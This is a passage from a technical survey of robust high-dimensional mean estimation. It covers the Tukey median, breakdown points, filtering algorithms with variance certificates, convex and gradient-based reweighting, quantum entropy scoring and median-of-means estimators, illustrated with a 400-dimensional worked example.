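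The Tukey median doesn't require a known covariance either. It moves with the data when we stretch or rotate them, so the guarantee holds in whitened coordinates even if the data haven't been whitened. But it needs more points than dimensions. Minsker and Shen note that when d exceeds n, every point in the convex hull of the data has the same depth, 1/n, and the centre of that set is the sample mean, which isn't robust.

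### Why nobody computes it

To compute the depth of even one candidate, we have to find its worst direction. Computing the Tukey median is NP-hard when the dimension is part of the input, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems that have no known fast algorithm. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) attributes this result to Johnson and Preparata (1978) and Bernholt (2006). The best known algorithms take time exponential in d.

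Trying directions at random doesn't help. Diakonikolas and colleagues compare it to looking for a needle in an exponentially large haystack. In the 400-dimensional example, the outliers are 20 standard deviations out along the diagonal but only about one standard deviation out along a typical random direction. Fewer than one direction in a million puts them even five standard deviations out.

Brute force works in low dimensions. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an algorithm that takes the ordinary median along each of 2^(O(d)) directions, spaced closely enough that every direction is near one of them, and then combines the medians by solving a large linear program. The error is O(ε) with about d/ε² samples, as for the Tukey median. But 2⁴⁰⁰ is about 10¹²⁰, so the algorithm is far too slow for the example.

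Fast approximations to the Tukey median exist, but they get worse as the dimension grows. However, NP-hardness only rules out a fast algorithm that works on every dataset (assuming, as most researchers do, that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms). When most of the data are Gaussian, any accurate estimate of the mean must be close to the Tukey median, as Diakonikolas and colleagues point out in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*. The efficient estimators found since 2016 therefore approximate the Tukey median on such datasets.

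Covariance estimation has the same difficulty. The classical robust choice is the minimum volume ellipsoid, the smallest ellipsoid that contains at least half of the data. Its shape, suitably rescaled, is the covariance estimate. A few distant outliers can't stretch it because it doesn't have to contain them. But finding the right half of the points is hard, and the usual shortcuts work poorly in high dimensions.

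Chen and colleagues propose a depth for matrices. It measures whether, in every direction, about half of the squared projections fall below a fixed multiple of the variance predicted by a candidate covariance. This amounts to matching the median absolute deviation in all directions. The deepest matrix has the best possible error in its worst direction, up to a constant, but they recommend computing it only in about ten dimensions or fewer.

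### The breakdown point

Before error bounds like these existed, statisticians mostly judged robust estimators by their breakdown point, the smallest corrupted fraction that lets an adversary push the estimate arbitrarily far. One corrupted point can do this to the sample mean, while the coordinate-wise median's error stays bounded until half of the data are corrupted.

The Tukey median does worse by this measure. In two or more dimensions, its breakdown point for a Gaussian is 1/3 if the adversary only adds points. If a third of the data is at one distant point, that point has depth 1/3. The true mean also has depth 1/3, because half of the remaining two thirds lies on each side of it. If the adversary can delete inliers as well, Zhu and colleagues guarantee that the median won't break down only when the corrupted fraction is below 1/4, in three or more dimensions. They show that 1/4 is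 the exact limit for symmetric distributions in general, using four equally likely points at the corners of a square. The adversary lifts one corner out of the plane and over the square, so that the four points form a tetrahedron. Every point inside it has depth 1/4, however tall it is. They also describe an estimator whose breakdown point is 1/2, which looks for the symmetric distribution whose half-space probabilities best match the data.

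An estimator can have a high breakdown point and still be inaccurate. At ε = 0.1, the coordinate-wise median is far from breaking down but has an error of 2.8 on the example, compared with 0.14 for the Tukey median. Chen and colleagues make the same comparison in general terms and conclude that robustness and error rates must be studied together.

The limit of one half also applies only to estimators that move with the data, meaning that adding a constant to every point adds the same constant to the estimate. An estimator that always returns zero never breaks down, but it is useless. *Breakdown and groups* argues that the concept of breakdown is more fragile than people suppose, even for estimators that move with the data. If the good points are a tiny group lying almost on a straight line, it may be possible to find them when 99% of the data are noise.

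### When almost half the data are bad

Most error bounds assume that ε stays below some constant smaller than one half, and their hidden constants can grow without limit as ε approaches it. In October 2026, Peng and Neykov worked out the best possible error for the whole range, against an adversary who sees the data and replaces k of the n points. For identity covariance, the smallest worst-case expected squared error is, up to constants that do not depend on ε, the larger of

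d/(n(1 − 2ε)) and ε²·log(e/(1 − 2ε)).

The first term is the clean-data error d/n with n − 2k points instead of n. The adversary can force this error by leaving n − 2k points alone and grouping the other 2k into pairs. It then picks a decoy mean that is as plausible as the true one given the untouched points. In each pair, it replaces one point, chosen at random, with a draw from a Gaussian around the decoy. Each pair now contains one point from each Gaussian in random order, so the pairs don't help distinguish the true mean from the decoy. With n = 40,000 and ε = 0.49, only 800 points still carry information about 400 coordinates.

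The second term grows slowly as ε approaches ½, because Gaussian tails are so thin that two Gaussians barely overlap once their means are a few standard deviations apart. With unlimited data, the lower bound on the error against this adversary is Φ⁻¹(½ + ε), which is 1.28 at ε = 0.4, 2.33 at ε = 0.49 and 3.09 at ε = 0.499. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) shows that the one-dimensional median already achieves this slow growth in Huber's model.

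If the mean is known to lie in a small region, the whole squared error can be held to at most about the square of the region's diameter. Knowing that most coordinates of the mean are zero lowers only the first term. If at most s of the d coordinates are nonzero, and s is small compared with d, then s·log(ed/s) replaces d in that term. For 10 nonzero coordinates out of 400, the factor drops from 400 to about 47.

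Peng and Neykov's estimator runs a tournament between candidate means. In each match, the candidate closer to the majority of the data points wins. Each new round uses a finer set of candidates around the previous winners. Without any restriction on the mean, the number of candidates in a round can grow exponentially with d, so the tournament is infeasible to run in 400 dimensions.

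## Estimating the mean by filtering

Filtering estimates a mean by deleting suspicious points until the sample covariance is close to the inliers' known covariance, and then averaging the remaining points. The covariance can be checked even though the true mean is unknown. If the inliers have identity covariance, the variance should be close to 1 in every direction, and outliers that move the mean far also push the variance above 1 in some direction. Whitening the data reduces any other known covariance to this case.

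### How a shifted mean shows up in the variance

Suppose a fraction ε of the points are outliers, and they move the sample mean by a distance s along a unit vector v. Because they make up only a fraction ε of the data, they must lie s/ε from the true mean along v on average. Their average squared distance is at least (s/ε)², so they add about

ε · (s/ε)² = s²/ε

to the variance along v. If 10% of the points shift the mean by 0.5, they add about 2.5 to a variance that should be 1. If only 1% of the points cause the same shift, they have to lie ten times as far out, and they add about 25.

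The exact formula splits the variance along v into three parts:

(1 − ε)·V_in + ε·V_out + ε(1 − ε)·D².

V_in and V_out are the variances of the inliers and the outliers along v, and D is the distance between their means. Suppose for now that the inliers have exactly the right mean and a variance of exactly 1. Then s = εD, and the total is at least (1 − ε)(1 + s²/ε). If the measured variance is at most 1 + λ, rearranging gives

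s ≤ √(ε(λ + ε)/(1 − ε)),

which is about √(ελ) when ε is small compared with λ. At ε = 0.1, a variance of at most 1.69 in every direction guarantees that the sample mean is within 0.30 of the truth, whatever the dimension.

Diakonikolas and Kane call this a certificate for the sample mean. Unlike the Tukey median, it is easy to compute, because the largest variance is the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance, which standard software finds quickly.

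The sample mean can be accurate even when the variance is too large to certify it. For example, outliers placed evenly on both sides of the true mean raise the variance without moving the sample mean. A filter deletes them anyway, which does little harm.

### Stability

Real inliers don't have exactly the right mean and variance. A finite sample is noisy, and under strong contamination the adversary also chooses which inliers to delete. Stability is the property that keeps both problems small. In Diakonikolas and Kane's definition, a set of inliers is (ε, δ)-stable if two things hold for every unit vector v and every way of deleting up to a fraction ε of the set:

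- the average of v·(x − μ) over the remaining points is between −δ and δ
- the average of (v·(x − μ))² over the remaining points is within δ²/ε of 1.

For a Gaussian with unlimited data, we can work out δ by finding the most damaging deletions. At ε = 0.1, deleting the top 10% along v (everything more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean) moves the mean furthest, lowering it by 0.195. Deleting the 10% of points furthest from the mean on either side changes the variance most, lowering it from 1 to 0.62. Both conditions hold with δ = 0.195, since the variance may then change by up to δ²/ε = 0.38. For small ε, the deleted points lie roughly √(2 log(1/ε)) standard deviations out, where log is the natural logarithm, so δ is of order ε√log(1/ε).

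With stability, the certificate also holds against an adversary who replaces points. If no eigenvalue of the sample covariance is above 1 + λ, the sample mean has an error of

O(δ + √(ελ)).

The surviving inliers' mean may be off by up to δ. The outliers then shift the sample mean away from the inliers' mean by εD. The variance formula still limits D, but less tightly, because the surviving inliers' variance may now be as low as 1 − δ²/ε, so the outliers can account for more of the total variance. At ε = 0.1 and a largest eigenvalue of 1.69, these two errors are at most 0.195 and about 0.35, so the total error is at most 0.55.

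A large enough sample is very likely to satisfy these conditions for every direction and every deletion at once. In a single direction, the worst deletion just cuts off a tail, and the tails of a large Gaussian sample are close to those of the Gaussian itself. The probability that sampling noise in one direction exceeds ε is about e^(−cnε²) for some constant c. To cover all directions, it is enough to check e^(O(d)) closely spaced ones, as in the brute-force algorithm for low dimensions. The probability that any of them fails is then at most about e^(O(d) − cnε²), which is tiny once n is a large enough multiple of d/ε². For 400 coordinates and ε = 0.1, d/ε² is 40,000.

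The stability of the inliers depends only on the sample before corruption, so the adversary can't affect it. The statistician can't test for it, because that would require knowing which points are inliers. Almost all later work uses stability and the variance certificate, which Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, describe as the ingredients that make simple reweighting methods accurate.

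### The algorithm

If the largest eigenvalue is small, the certificate applies and the sample mean is a good estimate. If it is large, its eigenvector gives a direction in which the outliers stand out. Diakonikolas and Kane trace this idea to work that predates the 2016 papers, on learning linear separators from maliciously corrupted examples, where a cruder removal rule left errors that grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

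The filter that Diakonikolas and colleagues gave in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions* takes the data, ε and an acceptable failure probability τ. It begins by discarding points so far from the rest that no inlier could plausibly be there, at distances well beyond √d. Then it repeats these steps:

1. Compute the mean μ̂ and the covariance Σ̂ of the current points.
2. Find the largest eigenvalue of Σ̂, written 1 + λ, and its unit eigenvector v.
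3. If λ ≤ C·ε·log(1/ε), where C is a constant, stop and return μ̂.
4. Compute each point's distance from the mean along v, which is |v·(x − μ̂)|.
5. Find a number T for which the share of points at a distance greater than T + 3√(ελ) is more than 8e^(−T²/2) + 8ε/(T² log(d log(d/(ετ)))).
6. Delete those points and go back to step 1.

Step 5, the tail test, finds a distance beyond which there are several times more points than a Gaussian would produce. For a Gaussian, the share of points more than T standard deviations from the true mean is at most 2e^(−T²/2). The term containing ε/T² allows for sampling noise in the tails. The extra distance 3√(ελ) is needed because the filter measures from the sample mean, which the outliers have moved. By the certificate, the sample mean is off by no more than this, so any point that fails the test is also more than T from the true mean.

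### One round on the 400-dimensional example

Take the earlier example of 400 coordinates, a true mean of 0 and 10% of the points at (1, 1, …, 1), and suppose there are 40,000 points. Along the diagonal, the outliers are at 20 and the sample mean is at 2. The variance along the diagonal is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20² − 2² = 36.9.

The theory gives the stopping threshold only up to the constant C. With C = 3, the threshold is 1 + 3 × 0.1 × log 10, or about 1.7. It can't be much closer to 1 at this sample size, because sampling noise alone raises the largest eigenvalue of 36,000 clean points in 400 dimensions to about 1.2.

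Since 36.9 is far above 1.7, the filter goes on to the tail test. The allowance 3√(ελ) is about 5.7. With T = 3.1 and τ = 0.1, the test checks whether more than 7.6% of the points lie more than 8.8 from the sample mean. They do, because the outliers are 10% of the data and all lie at a distance of 18. An inlier would have to be at least 6.8 standard deviations from the true mean to be deleted, so the filter almost certainly deletes the 4,000 outliers and no inliers. In the next round the largest eigenvalue is about 1.2, and the filter stops. The error has fallen from 2.0 to about 0.1, which is the sampling noise of a clean sample of 36,000 points.

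Several rounds are necessary when the outliers lie in different directions. Suppose half of them are still at (1, 1, …, 1), and the other half are 10 standard deviations out along a perpendicular direction. The variance is about 20 along the diagonal and about 6 along the other direction. The first round deletes the group on the diagonal but not the other group, which looks ordinary when projected onto the diagonal. The second round finds the other direction and deletes the remaining outliers.

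### Why filtering makes progress

In the example, the filter deleted only outliers. In general it can't avoid deleting some inliers, but it deletes more outliers than inliers in every round. Under the tail test, it deletes the points beyond the cutoff only if they make up more than 8e^(−T²/2) of all the points. Apart from sampling noise, at most about 2e^(−T²/2) of the inliers lie there, so at most about a quarter of the deleted points are inliers.

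The proof also has to show that a suitable T exists whenever the filter hasn't stopped. Suppose there were none. Then the share of points beyond any distance t would be at most about 8e^(−t²/2), and the share of outliers beyond t would be no more than this and no more than ε. Adding up the squared distances under these two limits, the outliers could contribute at most

2ε·log(8/ε) + 2ε

to the variance, leaving aside the allowances for noise and for the shifted mean. This is of order ε·log(1/ε), so if C is large enough, the filter would already have stopped at step 3.

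The constants in this argument are loose. At ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1.1, so the proof needs a stopping threshold above 2.1. With a threshold of 1.7, the variance could be too high even though no valid cutoff exists. Anyone tuning the algorithm for real data has to decide what the filter does in that case.

The process ends because every round lowers the number of outliers still in the data plus the number of inliers missing from it, and this total can't go below zero. Under strong contamination the total starts at no more than 2εn, since each replacement removes one inlier and adds one outlier. Because it only falls, the number of missing inliers never exceeds 2εn. The argument therefore stays valid from round to round, and a sample that is stable under deletions of up to 2εn points still satisfies the certificate at the end.

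Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that filtering takes at most d rounds, up to logarithmic factors. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) gives a version that needs only a power of log(d/ε) rounds, so the total running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data, nd.

### The guarantee

When the filter stops, λ is at most C·ε·log(1/ε). Substituting this into √(ελ) gives ε√(C log(1/ε)), and δ is of the same order. The filter's error under strong contamination is therefore

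O(ε√log(1/ε)),

with probability at least 1 − τ, provided that ε is below some small constant and n is at least d/ε² times a power of log(d/(ετ)). The dimension affects how much data the filter needs but not the error it reaches.

In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the same error bound holds for non-Gaussian inliers if their covariance is the identity and their tails in every direction are no heavier than a Gaussian's, up to a constant. The bound is within a constant factor of the smallest achievable error for such inliers. If the inliers are Gaussian, the smallest achievable error is of order ε, so the filter's bound is larger by a factor of √log(1/ε), which is 1.5 at ε = 0.1 and 2.6 at ε = 0.001.

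### Outliers that pass the test

An adversary who knows about the filter does better by placing outliers where the Gaussian itself still has a noticeable number of points than by placing them 20 standard deviations out. Suppose it adds 10% outliers, all at the same distance from the true mean along one direction, with ordinary Gaussian values in all the other directions. The table gives the results for four distances, ignoring sampling noise.

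| Distance of the outliers | Shift in the mean | Variance along that direction | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 36.9 | Deletes them |
| 6 | 0.60 | 4.1 | Deletes them |
| 2.9 | 0.29 | 1.66 | Stops and keeps them |
| 2.15 | 0.21 | 1.31 | Stops and keeps them |

The value 2.15 is the distance t at which e^(−t²/2) equals ε for ε = 0.1, given by t = √(2 log(1/ε)). The tail test allows at least a fraction ε of the points to be that far out, so it would miss the outliers even if the filter reached step 5. In general, outliers at this distance shift the mean by ε√(2 log(1/ε)) and add about 2ε·log(1/ε) to the variance, an increase within the filter's tolerance. They cause the logarithmic factor in the error.

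Lowering the stopping threshold would expose outliers like these, but an adversary who can replace points can cancel the extra variance completely. Suppose it takes the lowest 10% of the inliers along one direction and moves them to 2.19 standard deviations above the true mean, without changing their other coordinates. Removing the lower tail reduces the variance, and the moved points raise it back to 1. The covariance matrix is still the identity, so no test of the covariance can detect the corruption, but the mean has moved by 0.39.

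If we knew the direction, we could take the median along it and be off by only 0.25, but the covariance does not reveal the direction, and there are far too many to try them all. An adversary who can only add points cannot cancel the added variance in this way. This helps explain why more elaborate algorithms can remove the logarithmic factor under additive contamination, while there is evidence that no efficient algorithm can do so under strong contamination. Bahng and Zhang state an efficient O(ε) guarantee for Gaussians under strong contamination, which conflicts with the evidence that Diakonikolas and Kane cite and seems to omit the logarithmic factor.

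### When the inliers have only bounded covariance

The tail test relies on knowing what the inliers' tails look like. If we know only that the inliers have variance at most 1 in every direction, a few of them may lie very far out, so no distance is suspicious in itself.

The floor is also higher here, of order √ε. At ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1, while ε√log(1/ε) is only about 0.02.

The filter in *Being Robust* for this case stops once the largest eigenvalue is at most 9. Otherwise it projects the points onto the top eigenvector as before, but then chooses the cutoff at random. It draws a number Z between 0 and 1 with density 2z, which favours larger values, and deletes every point whose distance from the sample mean is at least Z times the largest distance. A point's probability of deletion is therefore

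(its distance / the largest distance)².

*Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) uses an equivalent rule, with a cutoff drawn uniformly between zero and the largest squared distance.

The filter deletes each point with probability proportional to its squared distance, so the expected number of deletions from any group of points is proportional to the group's contribution to the variance. The inliers can contribute only a little more than their own bounded variance. When the total variance is above 9, outliers account for most of it, so the filter deletes more outliers than inliers on average.

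In the 400-dimensional example, this rule would delete all 4,000 outliers in the first round, because they are all at the largest distance, 18. An inlier's squared distance from the sample mean averages 5, so the rule would also delete an expected 36,000 × 5/18², or about 560, inliers. The Gaussian filter would delete no inliers, because it can use the known tails of the Gaussian.

If Z is small, a single round of the filter may delete a large share of the inliers. To bound this risk, Diakonikolas and Kane again count the remaining outliers plus the missing inliers. The expected total never rises from one round to the next, and it starts at no more than 2εn. Since the total can't be negative, the probability that it ever exceeds 6εn is at most one third. So with probability at least two thirds, the filter ends with enough inliers for the certificate to apply. With λ at most 8, √(ελ) is of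 order √ε, and the filter reaches the best possible error up to a constant. If the inliers' variance is at most σ² instead of 1, the error is O(σ√ε).

Deciding independently whether to remove each point, with the same probabilities, lowers the failure probability to e^(−Ω(εn)). Another option avoids randomness by reducing each point's weight. In lecture notes from the University of Washington, the weight of a point with squared distance τᵢ is multiplied by 1 − τᵢ/τ_max, where τ_max is the largest squared distance among points that still have weight. At least one point's weight drops to zero in each round, so the process ends after at most n rounds. But it may need about εn rounds, and Diakonikolas and Kane note that this makes it slower in practice. With a random cutoff, the number of rounds on real datasets with planted outliers was usually a small constant.

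Heavy tails also let a few extreme inliers ruin the sample covariance by themselves. The proof in *Being Robust* treats inliers more than 80√(d/ε) from the mean as outliers, which barely raises ε because there are so few of them. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia generalize this idea in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*. They prove that a large fraction of the inliers is stable, except with exponentially small probability.

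### Using the random rule on Gaussian data

The random rule has to be changed to reach the smaller Gaussian error. According to other lecture notes from the University of Washington, filtering on squared distances alone is not enough for Gaussian data, because the filter now has to detect much smaller amounts of extra variance. Suppose the total variance along v is 1.7 because 10% of the points are outliers nearly 3 standard deviations out. The inliers contribute about 0.98 of this variance and the outliers about 0.71, so deleting points in proportion to squared distance would remove more inliers than outliers.

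Diakonikolas and Kane solve this by giving a score of zero to every point except the fraction ε with the largest squared distances. Most of the inliers' variance comes from ordinary points near the middle, which now score zero. Stability limits how much the most extreme inliers can contribute, so if λ is at least 8δ²/ε, the outliers account for at least half of the remaining score. This universal filter requires no separate assumption about tails and reaches an error of O(δ) for any stable set of inliers, which for a Gaussian is again O(ε√log(1/ε)). *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) applies the same cutoff and random deletion to estimating means with few nonzero coordinates.

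Gaussian tails don't help much, however, if the covariance is unknown. Suppose we know only that the variance along a direction is between 0.5 and 1. A measured variance of 1 could come from clean data with variance 1, or from inliers with variance 0.5 and enough outliers to make up the difference. So the certificate has to allow a constant λ, and the error bound goes back to order √ε. Oliveira and colleagues note that filtering and reweighting methods do no better than this for a general unknown covariance, even when the inliers have light tails. To reach the smaller error for a general Gaussian, we therefore have to estimate the covariance robustly first.

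## Other algorithms for the mean

The filter reaches an error of O(ε√log(1/ε)) by deleting points until no direction has much excess variance. Several other algorithms match this error or come close. Most rely on the same certificate, that the empirical mean is accurate once the empirical covariance has no large eigenvalue, but reach it differently. The fastest take little longer than reading the data. Unless stated otherwise, the inliers have mean μ and identity covariance.

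### Convex programming

Instead of deleting points, we can give each point Xᵢ a weight wᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and each satisfies

0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1/((1 − ε)n).

The cap stops the weight from concentrating on a few points. With 40,000 points and ε = 0.1, the cap is 1/36,000 per point, so the 4,000 outliers can carry at most a ninth of the total weight.

Diakonikolas and colleagues look for weights that bring every eigenvalue of Σᵢ wᵢ(Xᵢ − μ)(Xᵢ − μ)ᵀ within O(ε log(1/ε)) of 1. Equal weights on the inliers do this, and any weights that do it give a weighted mean μ_w = Σᵢ wᵢXᵢ with an error of O(ε√log(1/ε)). (Their proof loosens the cap on each weight slightly, to 1/((1 − 2ε)n).) The set of good weights is convex because the matrix is linear in the weights, and convex sets are easy to search. But this set is defined using μ, which is what we want to find.

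The ellipsoid method can search a convex set without a full description of it. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains a solution and passes the centre to a separation oracle. This is a subroutine that either accepts the proposed weights or returns a linear inequality that the solution satisfies and the proposal violates. The method then discards the wrong side of the ellipsoid, encloses the rest in a smaller one and repeats. The oracle for the mean works as follows:

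1. Compute μ_w and the weighted covariance around μ_w.
2. Find the eigenvalue furthest from 1, written 1 + λ, and its unit eigenvector v.
3. If |λ| is below a threshold of order ε log(1/ε), accept the weights.
4. Otherwise, if λ is positive, return the inequality Σᵢ uᵢ(v·(Xᵢ − μ_w))² < 1 + λ, where u stands for any set of weights. If λ is negative, return the reverse inequality.

The inequality is still correct even though the oracle uses μ_w in place of μ. Let Δ be the distance between μ_w and μ. With equal weights on the inliers, the left side is at most about 1 + Δ², because measuring from μ_w instead of μ adds at most Δ². But outliers that cause an error of Δ add variance of order Δ²/ε, which is much larger. In the 400-dimensional example, equal weights on all points put μ_w at a distance of 2.0 from μ. The inlier weights then give 1 + 2² = 5, while 1 + λ is 36.9, so the inequality rules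 out the current weights and keeps the inlier weights.

Before the search, a pruning step discards any point that is farther than a constant times √(d log(n/τ)) from more than 2εn of the others, where τ is the acceptable failure probability. The procedure needs slightly fewer samples than the filter, on the order of (d + log(1/τ))/(ε² log(1/ε)). It runs in polynomial time, but the ellipsoid method is far too slow for a search over 40,000 weights.

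### Gradient descent on the weights

A simpler way to search is to start with equal weights and improve them step by step. Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent*, minimise the largest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance around μ_w, with weights of at most 1/((1 − 2ε)n). Each step of the descent does the following:

1. Compute μ_w and the top eigenvector u of the weighted covariance.
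2. Give each point the score (u·(Xᵢ − μ_w))². Apart from a constant that is the same for all points, this is the rate at which the objective grows with wᵢ.
3. Subtract a small multiple of its score from each weight.
4. Move to the nearest allowed weights, by subtracting one common number from all of them and clipping each to the range between 0 and the cap. Choose the number so that the weights add up to 1.

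The scores are the squared distances that the filter uses. Unlike the filter, gradient descent lowers weights gradually and can raise them again later.

The objective isn't convex, because μ_w moves with the weights, but Cheng and colleagues prove that every point where the descent could stop gives an accurate mean. This follows from the comparison used in the separation oracle. If the descent has stopped, shifting weight towards the inliers can't lower the objective, so the inliers' average score must be at least the current average, 1 + λ. But the inliers' average is at most about 1 + Δ², and λ is of order Δ²/ε whenever Δ is large. These conditions can all hold only if Δ is O(ε√log(1/ε)).

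The proven limits on the number of steps are very loose, at Õ(n²d⁴) for this objective and Õ(nd³/ε) for a smoothed version of it. With 40,000 points, 400 coordinates and ε = 0.1, the smaller limit is about 3 × 10¹³ steps. Cheng and colleagues think gradient descent may be more stable than earlier algorithms in practice, but their theorems don't establish this.

### Halving the dimension

Lai and colleagues divide the space into directions where the mean is already accurate and directions that need more work. Their algorithm for Gaussian data has five steps:

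1. Find the coordinate-wise median a and give each point the weight exp(−‖Xᵢ − a‖²/s²). Here s² is a constant times the sum of the variances, which robust one-dimensional estimates supply.
2. Compute the weighted covariance. Let V be the space spanned by the d/2 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and W the space spanned by the others.
3. In W, use the weighted mean as the estimate.
4. Project all the points onto V and return to step 1 with half as many dimensions.
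5. When one dimension is left, take the median.

An adversary can defeat the simpler algorithm that takes the median along the top eigenvector and the mean in all perpendicular directions. It places a few outliers far out on both sides of the true mean along one direction, which makes that direction the top eigenvector. The remaining outliers then shift the sample mean along a perpendicular direction.

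An adversary can't do this to half of the directions at once. Outliers much further than √d from the centre have almost no weight, so the outliers together add only O(εd) to the sum of the variances. If some direction in W had excess variance x, every direction in V would have at least as much, for a total of at least xd/2. So x is O(ε), and the outliers can shift the mean within W by only about √(εx), which is also O(ε).

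Each halving therefore adds an error of O(ε). These errors lie in perpendicular spaces, so their squares add, and about log₂ d halvings (about nine for d = 400) give a total error of O(ε√log d).

The error depends on the dimension, but the Gaussian version doesn't require ε as an input. It assumes that all directions have the same variance, but doesn't require the value of that variance. If the variances differ, the error bound rises to order √(ε log d) times the largest standard deviation. The guarantee is for Huber contamination. A MATLAB implementation is public. Forming the covariance matrix takes time of order nd², and finding all its eigenvectors takes another d³.

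### Reaching nearly linear time

Reading n points in d dimensions takes time nd, and one round of the filter takes little longer. Power iteration finds the top eigenvector of Σ̂ by starting with a random vector v and repeatedly replacing it with Σ̂v, rescaled to length 1. Since Σ̂v is the average of (Xᵢ − μ̂)·((Xᵢ − μ̂)ᵀv), each repetition takes about nd operations and doesn't require computing the full matrix Σ̂.

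The filter is slow when it needs many rounds, and it can need d rounds if an adversary spreads the outliers over d perpendicular directions with slightly different variances. With 4,000 outliers among 40,000 points in 400 dimensions, each direction gets ten outliers. If these ten are 63 standard deviations out, they add about 1 to the variance in that direction. The filter may then need 400 rounds, and the total time is of order nd², or 6.4 billion operations, instead of nd, or 16 million. When the inliers are only assumed to have bounded covariance, a round may remove very few points, and the time can reach order n²d.

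The first algorithm to avoid the extra factor of d came from Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*. It starts from a guess ν for the mean and finds the capped weights that minimise the largest eigenvalue of

Σᵢ wᵢ(Xᵢ − ν)(Xᵢ − ν)ᵀ.

Because ν is fixed, this is a semidefinite program, a convex problem with fast approximate solvers. When ν is far from μ, the minimum is about 1 + ‖ν − μ‖², since reweighting the samples cannot remove the contribution from the distance between ν and the inliers.

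If the minimum is within O(ε log(1/ε)) of 1, the algorithm returns the weighted mean, which is more accurate than ν. Otherwise it solves the dual problem, whose solution is a matrix showing that no weights can do much better. The top eigenvector of this matrix points roughly along the line from ν to μ, and the minimum gives the distance. The algorithm tries a step of that length in both directions and keeps the better one. Each step cuts the error by at least a quarter, and O(log d) steps are enough. In the 400-dimensional example, the coordinate-wise median starts 2.8 from the true mean, so the minimum is about 1 + 2.8², or 9, and the first step should be about 2.8 long.

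The total time is Õ(nd/ε⁶), which is nearly linear only if we treat ε as a constant. At ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁶ is a million, so if we ignore constants and logarithms, this algorithm would be faster than the filter's worst-case time of nd² only when d is above a million.

### Quantum entropy scoring

Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, removed the dependence on ε by scoring points along many directions at once. Each point's score is

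τᵢ = (Xᵢ − μ̂)ᵀ U (Xᵢ − μ̂), where U = exp(αΣ̂)/tr exp(αΣ̂).

The matrix exponential keeps the eigenvectors of Σ̂ and replaces each eigenvalue λ with e^(αλ). Dividing by the trace makes the new eigenvalues sum to 1. The score is then a weighted average of the point's squared distances along all the eigenvectors, with more weight on directions of high variance. At α = 0 every direction counts equally, and the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by d. As α grows, the score approaches the filter's, which uses only the top eigenvector. The name comes from quantum entropy, which measures how evenly U spreads its weight over directions. This U maximises the entropy plus α times the weighted average variance.

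Suppose three directions have variances 20, 18 and 1. For outlier detection, Dong and colleagues divide Σ̂ by its largest eigenvalue and recommend α = 4, which gives the directions weights of 59%, 40% and 1%. Outliers in either of the first two directions therefore get high scores, whereas the filter would use only the first direction.

The full algorithm for the mean of Gaussian data works with weights instead of deleting points:

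1. Find the largest deviation of the weighted covariance from the identity, and stop if it is O(ε log(1/ε)).
2. Add up the weighted covariances since the last restart, divide by the deviation at that restart, and compute U from the result.
3. Score every point with U. If the excess variance averaged over U's directions is already small, leave the weights alone.
4. Otherwise take the highest-scoring points that together carry a share 2ε of the weight, and lower their weights until their weighted total score has fallen to a quarter.
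5. Repeat from step 2. Once the deviation has fallen by a constant factor, restart the sum and go back to step 1.

The running sum ensures progress. If one direction kept a large variance over many rounds, its share of the sum would grow, U would concentrate on it, and the points causing that variance would lose weight. Dong and colleagues prove that each restart comes after O(log d) rounds and that the number of restarts is also logarithmic.

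Computing U exactly would be too slow. Because scores within 10% of the true values are good enough, the algorithm approximates the exponential by a short series and uses random projections to estimate lengths. Both use only products of the covariance with vectors, each of which takes time proportional to nd. The total time is Õ(nd) for every ε, and the error is O(ε√log(1/ε) + √(d/n)) under strong contamination. A second version handles inliers with bounded covariance, with an error of order √ε once there are enough samples. The public code implements outlier scoring but not the full estimator.

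### Estimators designed for heavy tails

With heavy-tailed data, the aim is an estimate that a few extreme but genuine values are very unlikely to ruin. Two estimators designed for this are simple and fast, but they don't protect against coordinated outliers in high dimensions.

Median of means splits the n points at random into k equal groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. For one-dimensional data with standard deviation σ, Chebyshev's inequality puts each average within 2σ√(k/n) of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further than this from the true mean only if at least half of the averages are, and the probability of that is at most e^(−k/8). For a failure probability of 0.001, 56 groups are enough.

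Each outlier can corrupt one group, so ensuring that most groups contain no outliers requires more than 2εn groups. At ε = 0.1, that means fewer than five points per group. For Gaussian data, grouping increases the error from outliers. With groups of m points, a fraction of about mε of the groups contains an outlier, while the group averages have a standard deviation of 1/√m. Outliers therefore shift the median of these averages by about 1.25ε√m, compared with 1.25ε without grouping. In d dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate separately multiplies the error by √d, as before.

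Jasper Lee and Paul Valiant's estimator starts from a median of means κ and corrects it. In one dimension, it finds the number a for which

Σᵢ min(a(Xᵢ − κ)², 1) = ⅓ log(1/τ),

and returns

κ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Xᵢ − κ)(1 − min(a(Xᵢ − κ)², 1)).

The estimator removes most or all of the influence of points far from κ and almost none of the influence of points near it. In total, it removes the equivalent of only about 1.5 points at τ = 0.01. For data with finite variance, its error approaches σ√(2 log(1/τ)/n), which is the best possible, including the constant factor.

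A natural extension to vectors replaces |Xᵢ − κ| with Euclidean distance. In the 400-dimensional example, raising the removal budget to 4,000 points, the number of outliers, would not help. The outliers are about as far from κ as the inliers are, so the error stays at about 2.0.

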